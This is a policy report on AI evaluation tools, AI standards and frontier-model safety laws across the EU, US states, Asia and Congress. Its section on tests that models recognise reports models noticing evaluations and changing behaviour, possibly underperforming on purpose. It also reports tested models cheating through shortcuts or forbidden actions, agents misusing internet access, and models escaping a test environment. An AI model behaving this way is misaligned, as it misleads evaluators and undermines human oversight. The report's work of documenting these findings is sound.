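| Tool | What it measures | What is public | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect (UK) | Whatever the tester loads into it | The software and many ready-made tests | UK AISI, other institutes, research groups such as METR |
| Cyber ranges (UK) | Whether a model can carry out a whole attack | Results and descriptions of the method | UK AISI |
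| CAISI's tests and guidance (US) | Mainly hacking and biological and chemical risks | Guidance and some results | CAISI; the guidance is also for companies and outside evaluators |
| AI Verify (Singapore) | Fairness, robustness and explainability, plus a company's procedures | The software and its checklists | Companies checking their own systems |
| Project Moonshot (Singapore) | Quality and safety of language models and applications | The software and many question sets | Developers and companies that deploy chatbots |
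| Evaluation guides (Japan) | Ten aspects of safety, including toxic output, privacy and security | The guides | Developers and providers |
| CAICT benchmarks (China) | General ability, harmful content, data leaks and ethics | Mostly summary results | Chinese developers |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's benchmarks (China) | General ability, harmful answers and some extreme risks | Software, question sets and research reports | Researchers and developers |

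CAISI has published more about how to test than about what it found in unreleased American models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released in draft in January 2026, gives guidance on tests that a computer runs and scores without human judges. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *New Report* followed in February with statistical methods for estimating how a model would do on other questions like those in a benchmark, which is what a buyer or regulator usually wants to know. That estimate is less certain than the score on the benchmark itself, because the benchmark's questions might happen to be easy. NIST tried the methods on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks.

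Guidance is newer on uplift, the most useful measure of danger, which is how much a model adds to what a person can do. NIST opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. Uplift is harder to measure than a model's score because it also depends on the person's skill and on what they could have done with a search engine.

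Singapore's tools mainly serve companies that want to check an AI product. The government introduced AI Verify in 2022, before ChatGPT, and designed it for conventional AI systems. A bank could use it to test whether a lending model treats groups of applicants differently, and then answer questions about how its staff oversee the model. AI Verify does not set a minimum ethical standard or guarantee that a system is free of risk. Project Moonshot, released in 2024, tests language models with benchmarks and automated attack prompts. Both tools can help a company that is about to launch a customer-service chatbot, but neither was designed to test whether a frontier model can take over a hardened network.

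Japan's institute published guides to evaluation and red-teaming in 2024. They explain what to examine, who should do it and at what stage of development. They leave much of the choice of tests to the evaluator, so two companies could follow the same guide and produce results that aren't comparable.

In China, CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, runs a general benchmark called Fangsheng and a separate one for safety. Both are distinct from the compulsory question banks that Chinese companies use before registering a service. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory offers OpenCompass, an open-source platform that has some of the same functions as Inspect, and SALAD-Bench, a set of about 21,000 questions that tests whether models give harmful answers. In 2025 the laboratory also tested models for hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. Chinese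 evaluators therefore test for more than forbidden political content, and the laboratory's 2025 tests overlap heavily with the work of UK AISI and CAISI.

The Western institutes and their Asian partners have started to agree on method. Their international network, now called NAAIMES, completed its first guidance in July 2026 (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover red-teaming, tests of AI agents, the design of new evaluations or the interpretation of results. The members have therefore agreed on how to run a fairly simple test properly, but not on how to run one like Zero Energy or what a government should conclude from any score.

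### Tests that models recognise, and other traps

Some models can now tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Developers reported signs of this in 2026 in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. GPT-6.2 Astra's break-in at Zero Energy still shows that it had the ability, whatever it suspected about its surroundings. Failures are less reliable evidence, because a model might underperform on purpose, and good behaviour is the least reliable.

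Testers can make tasks look more like ordinary work and search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Researchers have also altered internal signals associated with recognising a test to see whether a model then behaves worse. These methods help, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

A model's success on a test can also mislead evaluators if the model cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that UK AISI caught all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined taking shortcuts or forbidden actions in narrow hacking tasks. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1 percent. When the testers asked afterwards, the models called such conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Completing a task by a shortcut is poor evidence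 of the skill the task was meant to measure. But real attackers also take shortcuts, and a model's readiness to break explicit rules is worth knowing about. Evaluators need to read the logs to see how a model succeeded, because the success rate alone doesn't show this.

Test questions that have leaked into training data also inflate scores. One remedy is to build a new test, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy. Another is the voluntary programme NIST launched in July 2026, which tests models on data their developers have never seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will begin with models that interpret images as well as text, so it does not yet address the gravest dangers.

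Even a fresh and honest test may not predict what happens after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap". It cites a medical study in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The report argues that understanding the risk requires studying real deployments, including how different users interact with a system and what happens as a result.

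Before release, evaluators can narrow the gap by making tests more realistic, and UK AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges. But realism has become risky. The institute allowed internet access in its July tests because real attackers have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused its most dangerous hacking tests after agents misused that access, and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests. That month, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the U.S. agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, similarly advised organisations to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work after an incident. UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which made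 the test safer but less realistic, since almost any real attacker would have it.

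## Technical standards and how they acquire legal force

UK AISI could report that GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in 12 of 12 attempts, but no published standard sets how many successes are too many. In older industries, technical standards often set such limits. By July 2026, the main international committee on AI standards had published 44 and was working on another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The best-known AI standards describe how a company should manage its AI or run a test, but let the company decide what result is good enough.

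### From a draft to a duty

An international standard usually starts as a proposal from a national standards body, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). If enough other countries want to take part, their experts write drafts, and the national bodies comment on them and vote. In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), each country has one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The experts are mostly volunteers whose employers pay for their time, so large companies can take part more easily than charities or small firms.

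The simplest way to make a finished standard binding is to write it into a contract. Private companies can generally choose whether to follow the requirements for protecting sensitive information in NIST's Special Publication 800-171, but a clause in Pentagon contracts requires suppliers that handle such information to apply them. A supplier that falsely claims compliance can be sued for fraud. A hospital or bank buying AI can likewise require suppliers to meet an AI standard, though this binds only companies that want its business.

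The European Union gives some technical standards legal force through a presumption of conformity. Its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a quality management system, which is a documented set of procedures for developing, testing and monitoring their products. The European standard EN 18286 describes one. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the European Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law now presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the parts of the Act the standard covers. A provider can use another method but then has to show that it satisfies the Act. Authorities can still challenge a company that follows the standard, but they have to show what is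 wrong.

A government can also make a standard compulsory. Since September 2025, China's mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 has required online services to label AI-generated content. The visible label text on an image must be at least 5 percent as tall as the image's shortest side. Compliance with this rule is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the model that made the image is safe.

### Europe's unfinished set

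EU lawmakers deliberately kept the requirements for high-risk systems abstract and relied on standards to make them workable, as *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write those standards by April 2025. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, could not finish in time, and the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a Council of the EU timeline.

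The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation ETUC, reports that Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter adds that consensus is slow because JTC 21 has an unusually large and varied membership for a European standards committee. It also reports that parts of the Act had no counterpart in international work. For example, the Act protects fundamental rights, which engineers had little experience of turning into specifications.

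In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its public consultation went well. Any comments would wait for the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned the shortcuts could undermine consensus.

EN 18286, the first standard written to support the Act, came out in July 2026. Most of the others are still drafts. CEN and CENELEC sent the one on risk management out for consultation in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists the cybersecurity standard for planned publication in January 2027, and its *prEN 18229-1* lists the one on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, for May 2027. Accuracy and robustness are further behind. An earlier plan put them together in one part of a broader standard,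 but *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing by the German standards body DIN, shows robustness as a separate project that began on 4 August 2026, two days after the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

The EU has since amended the Act, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

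Outsiders also find it hard to follow how these standards are developed. On 27 November the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Standards bodies also normally charge for their documents. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required access to the toy standards in that case. The ruling matters for AI because a person rejected by a hiring system may want to know which rules its maker followed.

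### The American, international, Chinese and Russian families

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under its four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, works out where a system could cause harm, measures those risks and acts on them. The framework is voluntary and does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. It can still have legal effects, because Texas's 2025 AI law gives a defence to some companies that discover their own violations and substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI.

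The framework calls for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification suits the intended use. NIST is also preparing a TEVV standard through a "zero draft", a text that it writes with help from companies and researchers and then submits to a standards organisation, which may change it. In September 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, praised this approach as a route to voluntary standards based on industry expertise (Richards 2025, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*). In August 2026, NIST still had only an outline of the TEVV draft. NIST's *Outline* puts specific test methods in an appendix, partly because of their "lack of maturity".

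That month NIST also released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital and a bank need different tests, but if each designs its own, an outsider will struggle to compare the results.

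The international committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO runs jointly with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and covers how an organisation manages AI. Among other things, a company must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and audit itself. Private certification bodies can then inspect the company and issue a certificate. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those bodies.

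China marks mandatory national standards "GB" and recommended ones "GB/T". Its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has written both kinds for AI. A recommended standard can become hard to avoid if officials use it to decide whether to register a service, as they do with the generative AI standard.

Russia's national standards carry the prefix GOST R. They are generally voluntary but become binding if a law refers to them or a manufacturer publicly declares that its product complies. Russia has borrowed much of its AI series from ISO, and the series includes a Russian version of ISO/IEC 42001.

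### What each family requires on robustness

A system is robust if it keeps working when its inputs are unusual, damaged or deliberately altered. For example, stickers on a stop sign should not make a driverless car read it as a speed limit sign. Engineers can define this exactly for an image classifier f, which is robust at an image x if f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ that differs from x by no more than a chosen amount ε.

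The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers ways of checking robustness. Part 2 explains how to choose and apply formal methods, which use mathematics to prove a robustness property, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. Part 3 covers statistical methods, in which a tester tries many altered images and estimates how often the system fails. It was still a draft in February 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

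A pass mark would have to specify ε and the share of images for which the system must be robust. For a statistical test, it would also have to specify the required confidence level. None of the families sets these numbers for AI systems in general.

| Standard or framework | What it requires or offers | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Evidence that the system is valid and reliable, and a record of how far this holds outside the conditions in which it was developed | The organisation |
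| ISO/IEC 42001 | Documented testing measures and criteria for using them | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Methods for proving or estimating robustness | Whoever uses the method |
| EN 18286 (October 2025 draft) | Robustness among the system's requirements, and test plans with numerical limits or other verifiable measures | The provider |
| European robustness standard | Still in preparation | Not yet known |
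| China's GB/T 42888-2023, on machine-learning security | An assessment of the algorithm's security, including its robustness | No general figure |
| Russia's GOST R 70462.1-2022 | A Russian version of ISO's overview of assessment methods | No general figure |

China's standard for generative AI sets percentages that a service must meet, mainly for how often it produces or refuses prohibited content. These requirements show that a government can set numerical limits for language models if it decides what to count.

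There are good reasons for leaving robustness limits open. A music recommender can tolerate errors that a cancer scanner can't, so a single limit would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Standards for particular uses could solve that problem. Limits for frontier models are harder to set, because formal proofs take far more computation as networks grow and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two sentences. Changing one word can leave a request's meaning intact or turn it into a request for a weapon.

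### Certifying a process and showing that a system is safe

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the consultation draft of EN 18286, requires more than a consistent production process. It defines quality as compliance with the law and requires the provider to test each system before putting it on the market. But the provider chooses the limits for passing. Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applicants. One allows its software to wrongly reject 2 percent of qualified people, and the other allows 10 percent. If both can justify their choice and document their tests, both might conform, although one product could wrongly reject five times as many qualified applicants.

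The draft also relied on standards that did not yet exist. It covered the Act's risk management requirement only if the provider's risk management system complied with the Act, and it referred to another unfinished standard for accuracy testing. A provider that follows only EN 18286 may therefore have well-organised procedures but no agreed way to judge the results.

A management certificate can settle little about a particular model. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001. In June 2026, it and the Commerce Department disagreed about how serious a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was. The certificate did not help resolve the disagreement because the standard has no scale for jailbreak severity.

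Defenders of process standards reply that good procedures continue to work as a system changes, while a test covers one version at one moment. BSI, the British standards body, says that EN 18286 helps companies demonstrate how they control their AI activities over time. The draft requires providers to review changes, monitor systems in use and report serious incidents. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, a European consumer organisation that helped to write the standard, values it for turning legal requirements into processes that others can verify.

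The argument for process standards is persuasive for products that change often. Nobody could repeat every test after every update, and a company without procedures might not know which version it had tested. Process standards also require a company to write down its limits, which gives a regulator something specific to dispute. But the records show only what the company did and what it found. Someone with enough expertise and no stake in the sale still has to decide whether a 10 percent error rate is acceptable, and until there are agreed limits, reviewers will decide differently.

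### Crosswalks between frameworks

A company that sells AI in several countries would like to prepare one set of evidence for all of them. Governments have tried to help by publishing crosswalks, which are tables that match items in one framework to similar items in another. NIST and Singapore's media and technology regulator published one in October 2023 that links NIST's framework to AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit. Japan and the United States followed in 2024 with two crosswalks between NIST's framework and Japan's AI guidelines for business. The first, in April, compared their terms, and the second, in September, compared their advice to companies.

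These tables save work by showing, for example, where a company's existing documentation of robustness checks for AI Verify belongs in NIST's framework. But matching headings may not require equally strong evidence, and the tables do not supply a pass mark, which both frameworks lack.

The draft of EN 18286 includes a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 that shows the limits of the method. Most entries match whole chapters, such as "Product realization" with "Operation". The entry for "Strategy for regulatory compliance" lists no ISO clause. A company with an ISO certificate would therefore have done some of the work needed in Europe, but would still have to do the part that matters most to a European regulator.

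### Who shapes international standards

American officials worry that China uses standards committees to advance its companies' interests. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies and criticized companies for trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Some evidence supports this concern. In 2019 the Financial Times obtained documents showing that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards many developing countries adopt.

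Committee posts are a poor guide to influence, because officers are supposed to be neutral and a secretariat controls the timetable more than the text. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, a 2022 draft from iTeh Standards, shows that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) has provided SC 42's secretariat. But the committee first met in Beijing, in April 2018, and its first chair was a senior director at Huawei.

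Influence shows more clearly in whose texts other countries use. Even Russia has adopted SC 42's work, despite the break with the West. Europe has been more selective. JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, but it is developing its logging standard jointly with the international committee. Adoption does not show which country's experts wrote the decisive passages, and committees rarely publish enough drafting history for outsiders to tell.

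NIST uses zero drafts to gain early influence by giving a committee a complete text before anyone else does. This can't work for testing yet, because NIST has only an outline to submit. EN 18286 already has legal effect in the EU and is meant for foreign companies selling there as well as European ones. An American provider of high-risk AI may therefore have to deal with a European standard on testing procedures before its own government has proposed one.

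## Laws that oblige developers to show evidence of safety

A technical standard can let a company choose its own pass mark, but a law can require the company to disclose that choice to a regulator or the public. Laws on frontier AI differ in which models they cover, what the developer must show, who checks it, and what happens when a model or its paperwork does not meet the requirements.

These laws are most alike in what developers have to do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state bills, codes and voluntary commitments. Nearly all would have developers write and publish a safety framework, assess the dangers of their models and reduce them. They differ on which models and dangers are covered, and on whether anyone outside the company has to check its work.

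### The EU's rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, though it can argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it considers the model just as dangerous.

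The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and tampering. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and explain how it does so.

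A signatory decides in advance what level of risk it will accept. Before releasing a model, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the model stays within that level and under what conditions the explanation would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case. The Code also requires outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. CSIS reports that companies thought even this requirement went beyond the Act, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the Code's work on reducing technical risks, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The second exception could apply often, because few people outside the companies and government institutes can test a frontier model well.

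These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and, if those are not enough, test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If the tests raise a serious concern, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict sales of a model or have the model withdrawn. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information.

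A developer that has sent its report can release the model without waiting for approval, leaving the Commission to review it afterward. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026 the Commission had not fined anyone under these rules and was reportedly still preparing its first investigations.

The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, not on how much computation went into it. Under the 2026 amendment, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The Act does not cover purely military systems.

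### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Any developer of such a model must publish a report on it at release. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize for the state the risks from models it uses internally. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the revenue threshold applies only to the definition of a large developer, though CSIS treats it as a condition for the whole law.

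SB 53 doesn't require outside testing. In July 2025, lawmakers added a requirement to hire a third-party evaluator, but they later removed it, so a large developer only has to disclose the extent to which it used one. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation but cannot stop a release. A company that ignores its published framework violates the law, which makes its promises enforceable, but it can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

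New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's SB 53. The final version uses SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds and drops the requirement for third-party evaluation. Illinois's SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as enacted law, does require it. California's choices still matter most, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way the state applies SB 53 to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

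All three states' laws focus on catastrophic risks, which they define as risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A developer whose model could help someone mislead millions of voters would have to assess that risk under the European rules, but probably not under California's law.

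### South Korea, Japan and countries without an AI statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The compute threshold is again 10²⁶ FLOP, but a system must also meet other conditions, and officials said in January that no model yet qualified. A company that defies a corrective order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year. The law's requirements therefore look similar to Europe's, but they put very little pressure on a large developer.

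Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires companies to cooperate with government policy and allows officials to investigate harmful cases and give advice, but it sets no penalties. This may work better in Japan than elsewhere, because Japanese companies often follow official guidance that has no legal force. An American developer would probably have less reason to hand over an unfavourable test result under such a law.

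Britain has no general AI law, so existing regulators apply older rules in areas such as medicines, data and finance. The Labour government said in 2024 that it would place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has not passed a law to do so. Canada's proposed AI law died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Australia dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails in December 2025, and Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks.

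| Place | Which models | What the developer must show | Who checks | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, security | The AI Office; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Fines up to 3 percent of turnover; restriction or withdrawal |
| California | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties for large companies | A published framework and a report on each model | The attorney general, mostly after the fact | Up to $1 million per violation |
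| New York (from 2027) | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with further conditions | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | The science ministry | Corrective orders, then small fines |
| Japan | No fixed line | Cooperation with government requests | Government investigators | Advice and publicity |
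| UK | None | Nothing specific to frontier models | UK AISI, by agreement | No power to block or fine |

### Working out which side of the line a model is on

Most of these laws begin with a compute threshold. It counts all the arithmetic done in training, not the speed of the computers. For a language model, engineers usually estimate the total as

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. The model performs about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

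Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than three times the EU's threshold but about a third of California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, almost exactly matches these figures. A model of that size would cross the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion training tokens and California's after about 42 trillion.

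CSIS cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between the two thresholds. It infers that in practice SB 53 would cover only xAI and OpenAI. The law probably covers more companies than that. Developers seldom disclose their training compute, so public estimates will miss some models, and Anthropic published a framework in December 2025 specifically to comply with SB 53.

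A more serious difficulty is that computation is only loosely related to danger. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model on which R1 is built, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applied to the parameters in use, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Yet R1 rivalled the best American reasoning models on many tests when it appeared. As training methods improve, more models this capable will fall below any fixed threshold.

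The threshold also doesn't count most of what happens after training. For example, the harness that let Booz Allen's 15th-ranked model match the leader added no operations to that model's training.

Lawmakers know about this problem. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's stricter 2024 bill, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He then signed SB 53, which has the same weakness. New York's legislators tried to include distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, but gave up. CSIS thinks they probably realised that naming one technique would leave out the next. The EU's approach is better because it can designate a model that falls below the threshold, but this works only if someone notices the model in time.

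Even so, compute thresholds have a major practical advantage because developers can calculate before training begins whether a model will cross them. The U.S. government's classified hacking benchmark measures danger far more directly, but it can't be used until there is a model to test. A compute threshold is a sensible way to decide which developers must run tests, although it is a poor predictor of the results.

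### Who would test, and who could block, under the bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law like these, and the case for one grew stronger after the Fable affair. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that Congress should legislate as soon as possible, even if Commerce was right to act in June.

Several proposals would change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under consideration in early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth draft, from Anthropic, became public in October.

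| Proposal | Who tests | Who could block a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators, who would need no licence | The government, if it persuaded a court |

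The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Companies could not use a model, even internally, until it met government standards. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI development. Maloy, a Republican, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should show they have "done their homework" before wide release. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill would take 18 months to come into effect, and three new generations of models could appear in that time.

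Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would largely write into law what the Trump administration already does informally.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in July, before she revised it. Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish a report on each new one. Those that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those that spend at least $10 billion would have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The organisation would have to tell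 the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Secretary could then suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written one. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A developer that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. The bill would also make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, Commerce would have had to argue that a bypass of Fable's safeguards threatened dozens of lives or $1 billion in damage, which looks difficult on the public evidence. Officials might still have used export controls for another stated reason.

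Two details of the July text would weaken the evidence it produced. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree. The regulator could also raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it, so the bill might not cover an efficient, dangerous model like the ones discussed above.

A law's definitions can matter as much as the powers it grants. FPF notes that the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, unlike the state laws, did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. The July bill, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), does. If criminals used a model for a thousand separate break-ins costing $1 million each, the June draft could have counted the total of $1 billion, but the July bill probably would not.

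The threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in Anthropic's draft bill, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* emphasizes, is the one California already uses. The draft is unusual because the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model, as The Next Web reported in October. Under the July FRONTIER text, the government could act first and defend itself later. Going to court first would have protected Anthropic in June, but it would be a bad arrangement if a model were already copying itself across the internet.

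In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a more drastic bill, which would require a "kill switch." It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). CSIS, whose analysis ends in June 2026, had concluded that such provisions had lost support since SB 1047.

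### Paying for the testers

Under July's FRONTIER Act bill, developers would choose and hire the verifiers that assess them. Before 2008, issuers of mortgage securities likewise paid the credit rating agencies that gave those securities top ratings. The bill has some protection against this conflict of interest, because the government would license the verifiers and Congress's auditors would report every year on the verifiers' independence. Government testers don't have this conflict, but they need public money, and Congress has so far offered little.

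A narrower bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would put CAISI into law under another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it authorises $20 million a year until 2032, compared with up to $10 million that Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also tried and failed to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Placing government evaluators inside every leading AI company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would require far more than $20 million a year, because the government would be competing with those companies for staff.

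Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, would divide AI safety testing between the government and outside groups. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide explains that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need government specialists, while outside groups could test whether AI agents deceive their operators. This is sensible because classified knowledge helps much more with the weapons tests. Cantwell's framework is still a set of principles, with no bill text or settled penalties.

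### Whether Washington should override the states

The longest-running argument in Congress over AI is about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The Trump administration has pressed for preemption since 2025. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the proposal a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling. The July FRONTIER text was narrower but directly targeted SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law, and its summary listed no expiry date.

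Senators were negotiating their own version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their September draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, created a power to block models and overridden state laws. Two days later, ARI (2026) and many other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state law. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

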